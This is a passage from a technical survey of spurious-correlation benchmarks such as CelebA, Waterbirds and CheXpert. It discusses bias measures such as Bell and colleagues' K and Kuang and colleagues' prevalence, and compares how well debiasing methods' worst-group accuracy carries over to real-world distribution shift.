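Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to hair length. Almost no light-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits have short hair, so a classifier that uses short hair to predict that someone is a man makes more of its errors on dark-skinned women. A developer would therefore add short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone to the training data, rather than more dark-skinned women. A hidden cue could cause the same kind of mistake in CelebA, where testers divide blond people by gender but do not record hair length.

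Generated images have hidden cues too. When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened a man's hair, the generator often added a beard, which may be why longer hair did not raise the error rate for men. When they made dark-skinned male faces look female, it tended to add earrings. They could adjust for beards, which had been rated, but they noticed the earrings only after collecting the ratings. StyleGAN2 also produces mostly white faces unless a user directs it to produce others. Small visual flaws that people overlook can still affect a classifier.

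A version for Blond_Hair would vary hair colour, hair length and perceived gender independently, and have people rate the hair colour in each image. The generator might well fail to vary these attributes independently, because it learned from photographs that may contain the same associations as CelebA. For instance, it might soften a man's features when it makes his hair blond. The tester should also compare accuracy on generated and real images of blond women, a group with plenty of photographs. If a classifier did much worse on the generated images, its errors on generated blond men could be due to the generator rather than to gender or hair length.

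## Judging what the result says about real-world shift

If the labels prove reliable and nobody finds a serious hidden cue, the designer must decide what each model's four group accuracies imply about photographs from outside CelebA. The table lists the inferences people are most likely to draw.

| Inference from a CelebA result | Justified? | Condition, or evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on gender or on something that goes with it | Yes | The gap between blond women and blond men survives class weighting and a label check |
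| The method reduces that reliance | Yes | All four groups occur in training, and the gain exceeds the sampling error |
| Accuracy will stay above the worst-group score if the group proportions change | Yes, within sampling error | The images in each group stay of the same kind |
| The model ignores cues that nobody labelled | No | Labels or matched images for those cues |
| The method would work without any blond men in training | No | A test that leaves the group out |
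| Accuracy will hold for other cameras, countries or decades | No | Labelled images from there |
| The model will match another organisation's idea of "blond" | No | A sample labelled by that organisation |
| The best method on CelebA is the best for another dataset | No | Scores on data with a similar problem |

Most changes outside a benchmark alter the images within each group. Castro and colleagues give the example of a program that outlines brain tumours. Its developers train it on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla machine, mostly of older patients, and clinics then use it with 1.5-tesla scanners. The new images differ in quality (acquisition shift), and patients of other ages differ in brain size and tumour type (population shift). Both kinds of shift would occur if a hair-colour classifier trained on professional portraits of celebrities were used on phone pictures of the public.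 Its users might not notice, because new images come without correct labels to compare against.

### When the blond men change

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) changes one detail of the CelebA benchmark so that no blond man in the training set wears glasses and every blond man in the test set does. The table gives worst-group accuracy for methods that use group labels. LISA trains on blended images, and this version of DFR uses training images instead of validation images.

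| Method | Original CelebA | Blond men with glasses at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| DFR | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% |

PDE had the best score on the original test but lost the most, almost 35 points. Jo and colleagues' own method shifts each training image's features a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, then trains on the shifted features. The maximum distance is ε/√n for a group of n images, so the smallest groups get the most protection.

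Sampling error can't explain drops of this size. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026), which also tests on a shifted group of blond men, lists 116 test images for that group. At 60% accuracy, the standard error for 116 independent images is about 4.5 points.

Besides changing the men's appearance, the modification creates a new spurious correlation, because no man with glasses in the training set is blond. The test images therefore combine three attributes that never occur together in training, and the new correlation predicts the wrong answer for them. Blond men with glasses may also have been harder to classify before the change, for instance if more of them are going grey. Training on blond men with and without glasses and scoring only those with glasses would separate these explanations. A comparable change in Waterbirds, from waterfowl to seabirds, did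 much less harm. Group DRO scored 91.7% after the change and 94.1% on the original task with corrected labels.

A cue that the designer never considered also divides the images into groups, and methods that rely on declared groups don't directly protect these groups. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on group DRO when a group is omitted. Any set of groups contains at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either ERM was already optimal for the remaining groups or some optimal solution for them does worse than ERM on the omitted group. The intuition is that ERM minimises the average loss over all groups, so a model that does better than ERM on some groups must do worse on others.

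We can't tell from the theorem how often an omitted group suffers. In one of the paper's experiments on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, group DRO had labels for race but not for gender. It still reached 69.6% on the worst-performing combination of race and gender, compared with 41.7% for ERM.

### Bell and colleagues' requirements for a benchmark

If benchmarks for spurious correlation all measured the same ability, they would rank methods in roughly the same order. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) checked this using worst-group accuracies published by Yang and colleagues. Scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with scores on CelebA, and negatively with scores on NICO++, which shows objects and animals in settings such as grass, water or dim light. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.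 Scores vary by a similar amount on both benchmarks, with standard deviations of about six points, so the disagreement isn't a sign that methods have run out of room to improve.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

1. **ERM failure.** Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of ERM's group accuracies.
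2. **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should agree with others that pose a similar problem, and agree less with those that don't.

Convergent validity needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues argue that the difficulty a spurious correlation causes depends on how strong the association is, how easily a model learns the cue, and how easily it learns the target. To capture all three, they train the same network twice, once with ERM and once with group reweighting. They then compare how well the two models predict the labels of the worst test group:

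K = log [ P(Y_wg | X_wg, M_RW) / P(Y_wg | X_wg, M_ERM) ]

Here X_wg and Y_wg are the images and labels of the worst group, M_RW is the reweighted model and M_ERM is the ordinary ERM model. This ratio of likelihoods is a Bayes factor. The published values make sense only as averages per image. If they are averages per image and the logarithms are natural, CelebA's K of 2.39 means that the probability the reweighted model assigns to the correct label of a worst-group image is typically about eleven times the probability ERM assigns to it.

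K can order benchmarks quite differently from a measure of association alone. In CelebA, knowing the gender removes about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about hair colour. In Waterbirds, knowing the background removes about 0.54 bits of uncertainty about the type of bird, yet K is only 1.32. The measure in bits does not account for what is easy for a model to learn, and it averages over all images, so the few blond men barely affect it.

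Bell and colleagues tested K by altering datasets. K rose when they strengthened the association in CelebA and Waterbirds. In Waterbirds, it fell when they covered the backgrounds with noise and rose when they covered the birds instead. Changing the learning rate or batch size barely affected the ranking of benchmarks by K, but random errors in the attribute labels made K less sensitive to the correlation.

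Eight existing benchmarks were assessed with 22 methods, and the results also include Colored MNIST. The last column of the table shows how quickly a benchmark's agreement with the others falls as the difference in K grows, so higher is better. MetaShift involves telling cats from dogs indoors and outdoors, MultiNLI involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and ImageNetBG tests reliance on image backgrounds.

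| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM's group accuracies | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

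CelebA meets all three requirements and has the highest K of any benchmark tested. ImageNetBG meets none of them, and MultiNLI fails on convergent validity.

The convergent validity scores are the weakest part of the analysis. Each score is the slope of a line through a handful of other benchmarks, and interpreting it requires assuming that K captures what the benchmarks have in common. K also mixes two problems in CelebA, because weighting by group size corrects for both the rarity of blond hair and its link with gender. K could therefore be well above zero even if 15% of both women and men were blond. Replacing M_ERM with a class-weighted model would isolate the part of K due to gender.

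Some of the disagreement between CelebA and Waterbirds may come from flaws in Waterbirds. Its smallest training group has only 56 images, and Jo and colleagues note that three of its "waterbird" species are landbirds. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* excludes it for these reasons and because the performance of existing methods on it has reached a ceiling. The two datasets also differ in design. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Waterbirds is the only one of four standard benchmarks, including CelebA, whose distribution changes between training and test.

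### Choosing the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues use K to choose a method for a new dataset. They calculate the dataset's K, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and choose the method that does best on that benchmark. They tried this on seven benchmarks, treating each in turn as the new dataset, and on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world.

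Of the three selection rules, the recipe had the best or joint best worst-group accuracy in five of the eight cases, but the gains were small. It averaged 0.35 points higher than always using group DRO, the method with the best average over all benchmarks. It averaged about half a point lower than always using plain resampling, which had the best average over the valid benchmarks. Most of that loss came from MetaShift, where the recipe chose LISA and scored 7.7 points lower than resampling.

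Dollar Street is the closest thing to a real application in the study. Its task is to recognise 42 kinds of object, and its groups are world regions. NICO++ had the K closest to Dollar Street's, and the best method on NICO++ was focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model finds hard. On Dollar Street's worst region, focal loss reached 59.25%, compared with 58.81% for resampling and 58.65% for group DRO. These small gaps only weakly support the recipe, and comparing three mitigation methods doesn't show that any of them beats ERM. Bell and colleagues point out that Dollar Street's low K suggests its errors have other causes, and they question whether methods designed for spurious correlations are the right way to make object recognition less Western.

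CelebA is also an outlier on this scale. The nearest dataset is CheXpert, with a K of 1.35, so someone whose own data had a K of 2 would have little besides CelebA for guidance. Bell and colleagues firmly believe that CelebA should not be used as a benchmark, because tying hair colour to a binary gender label reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

### How strong the cue is and how many images carry it

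Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, ask whether the correlations in benchmarks resemble those in data that nobody has resampled. They measure the bias of each value of the spurious attribute separately. The bias magnitude of a value a is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the labels overall and the labels among images with that value:

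magnitude(a) = Σ_y P(y) · ln [ P(y) / P(y|a) ]

Bias prevalence is the share of images whose value of the attribute has a magnitude above a threshold θ:

prevalence = Σ P(a), over all values a with magnitude(a) > θ

When θ is 0.1, the existing benchmarks have a prevalence of 1, because every image carries a misleading cue. Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large set of web photographs, and 0.15 for race and predicted risk of reoffending in COMPAS, a table of criminal risk scores.

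The group counts give the corresponding values for CelebA.

| Version of CelebA | Magnitude, women | Magnitude, men | Prevalence at θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training split | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| *OoD-Bench*, training 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 |
| *OoD-Bench*, training 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1 |

In the natural split, only the men's images carry a strong cue. The environments Ye and colleagues subsampled have the same pattern as the benchmarks Kuang and colleagues criticise. Results on the natural split are therefore somewhat more relevant to data like COCO than results on the subsampled environments, though 0.42 is still several times higher than 0.08.

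The choice of target also matters. Kuang and colleagues group CelebA with the benchmarks, but they studied Heavy_Makeup and Male. The shares estimated earlier give that pair a magnitude of about 0.16 for women and more than 1 for men, so its prevalence is 1 even without subsampling.

They also prove that high prevalence requires an unusual kind of dataset. Let w be the share of women and t the share of blond images. Since the overall blond share is an average over women and men, the deviations on the two sides have to balance:

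w · [P(blond|woman) − t] = (1 − w) · [P(non-blond|man) − (1 − t)]

The blond rate among women can exceed the overall blond rate t by at most 1 − t, and the rate among men can fall below it by at most t. If w is the share of women, both deviations can reach their maximum only when w(1 − t) = (1 − w)t, which means w = t. CelebA is 58% women and 15% blond, so gender cannot be a strong cue for hair color in both groups. The men's deviation is 86% of its maximum, and the women's is 11%.

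Even if two attributes are equally common, the cue won't be strong in every image if both are rare. Suppose 5% of images have the target, 5% have the cue, and the association is at 90% of its maximum. The magnitude is then 2.0 for images with the cue but only 0.07 for the rest, so the prevalence is 0.05. For the cue to be strong in every image, the two attributes must be about equally common, and the share of images with each must be not too far from half.

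The proof requires the shares to match only in the limit of a very strong association, and at a low threshold they can differ much more. The claim that real data generally have low prevalence also rests on few examples. Besides COCO and COMPAS, Kuang and colleagues show two tables of income and credit data that lack the benchmark pattern. Still, the argument from shares applies widely, because most attributes in a face dataset are far from equally common.

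### Debiasing methods under weaker or rarer cues

Kuang and colleagues built several versions of Colored MNIST, with ten digits and ten background colours, to test whether prevalence affects debiasing methods. All the methods they compared work without group labels. LfF deliberately makes its first network biased, and BE LfF is a version that makes that network more biased. DisEnt is meant to separate the cue's features from the target's and recombine them. The table gives average accuracy on balanced test data.

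| Association in training | ERM | LfF | DisEnt | BE LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 75.2% | 84.1% |
| Each colour has its own digit 50% of the time | 91.7% | 69.7% | 74.9% | 83.5% |
| One colour has its own digit 98% of the time | 89.8% | 63.3% | 72.2% | 82.3% |
| Each colour has its own digit 98% of the time | 53.4% | 64.6% | 67.4% | 67.6% |

The methods beat ERM only when every colour is a strong cue. With weaker cues, rarer cues or none, they score 7.5 to 26.5 points below ERM.

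Kuang and colleagues trace the failure to the biased network. When most images have no strong cue, this network learns to recognise the digits and classifies ordinary images correctly. The second network then gives those images little weight, although they are the best source of information about the target. The researchers therefore cut each image into patches and shuffled them before training the biased network, which makes shapes hard to learn but leaves the colour intact. This raised LfF from 69.7% to 91.1% on the version with 50% matches, almost level with ERM. On CelebA, it raised JTT's worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 81.6%.

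Whether the two intermediate versions count as "low prevalence" depends on the threshold. At the θ of 0.1 used for COCO, both have a prevalence of 1, because even a weakly informative colour exceeds that threshold. At a threshold of 1, prevalence is 0 for the version with 50% matches and 0.1 for the version with a single biased colour. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the accuracy figures, but those figures don't show how group DRO or DFR, which use group labels, would perform in these conditions.

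Severe benchmarks are still useful for judging a single model, since a stress test is supposed to be harsher than ordinary use. A strong shift exposes reliance on a cue even when a mild shift would lower accuracy too little for the drop to show up in 180 photographs. An application might also one day encounter a group mixture that nobody expected.

The reply is much less convincing when the benchmark is meant for choosing a training method. LfF beats ERM by 11 points under the severe association but loses by more than 20 points under the milder ones, so someone who picked LfF for its stress-test score would usually be worse off than with ERM. A designer can guard against this by adding training sets of equal size with weak and zero correlation, which CelebA can supply at up to 5,548 images each.

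### Whether gains on CelebA carry over

The most encouraging evidence comes from *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024), which resampled CelebA into 720 tasks with different attribute pairs, sizes and shifts, and ran five training methods on each. It then trained a small network on most of these tasks to predict which methods would do well, given only a few numbers such as the size of the training set and the strength of the correlation.

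This selector also worked on 129 tasks made from MetaShift. With a ResNet-18, it chose a method within five points of the best in 81% of cases. Its choices had an average worst-group error of 39.0%, compared with 47.1% for ERM and 36.4% for a perfect selector. Always discarding images from the larger groups gave 40.1%, so this one fixed rule achieved most of the gain over ERM. When Jiang and Teney replaced the network with a decision tree, the tree's rules favoured ERM or oversampling for mild shifts and undersampling for severe ones in larger datasets. This fits Kuang and colleagues' finding that ERM is hard to beat when the cue is weak.

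The MetaShift tasks are also resampled attribute pairs, so the result shows transfer from one benchmark of this kind to another. Jiang and Teney describe WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arose in practice, as a crucial next step.

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested 26 methods on shifts built from the attributes of CelebA and four other datasets, and on natural shifts in wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides. They conclude that a model which improves under one type of shift tends to improve under others, and that simple image augmentation does best overall. This is the strongest reason to expect some carry-over from constructed shifts to natural ones. But the first conclusion is about types of shift, such as a spurious correlation or an attribute value missing from training,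 so it doesn't show that a method's rank on CelebA predicts its rank on wildlife photographs.

Other comparisons are less favourable. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully tuned ERM matched the best specialised methods across seven datasets, each with several domains. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) reports that no method was best under all shifts and that performance depended on the attribute. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025), IRM and similar methods did poorly on real images, while CORAL, another specialised method, failed on the correlation shift in Colored MNIST. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that even methods that excel on synthetic tasks still have large performance gaps on WILDS. Bell and colleagues found that the best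 methods also differ from one WILDS dataset to another.

Gourabathina and colleagues' scores can be used to compare CelebA directly with medical data. GRACE is an international registry of patients with acute heart disease, and MIMIC-IV contains intensive-care records. The groups combine age and sex in GRACE, and race and gender in MIMIC-IV. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the validation data have labels for all groups. CRT retrains the last layer on balanced classes, and ReWeightCRT retrains it with class weights. CVaR DRO focuses on the examples with the highest loss, and AFR refits the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples. MARLA, Gourabathina and colleagues' own method, makes a small correction along the directions where errors cluster.

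| Method | CelebA | CheXpert | MIMIC-IV | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6% | 41.7% | 72.1% | 93.3% |
| CVaR DRO | 62.2% | 50.2% | 76.2% | 88.9% |
| CRT | 70.4% | 74.0% | 76.0% | 86.8% |
| ReWeightCRT | 71.1% | 73.9% | 73.8% | 85.9% |
| JTT | 81.1% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 90.2% |
| AFR | 82.0% | | 75.3% | 87.6% |
| MARLA | 85.0% | 75.2% | 79.0% | 95.0% |

All six alternatives beat ERM on CelebA, but five of them fall below it on GRACE. The rank correlation with CelebA is 0.77 for CheXpert, 0.25 for MIMIC-IV and 0.14 for GRACE. These figures are very rough because they are based on only six or seven methods, and some of the CelebA scores come from the methods' original papers. The pattern is still plausible. ERM fails badly on some groups in both CelebA and CheXpert, which also have the two highest values of K. On GRACE it already scores 93.3% on the worst group, so other methods have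 little room to improve on it and much more room to do worse. GRACE and MIMIC-IV also consist of tabular records, and poor performance on a neglected group of patients is a different problem from poor performance at a new hospital.

The direct test for faces would be to rank methods on CelebA and then score the same trained models on blond men in a separately collected set of ordinary photographs, but no published study seems to have done this. It would need hair labels that follow CelebA's practice, enough different men to keep the sampling error small, and many methods. With only 20 methods, an observed correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77.
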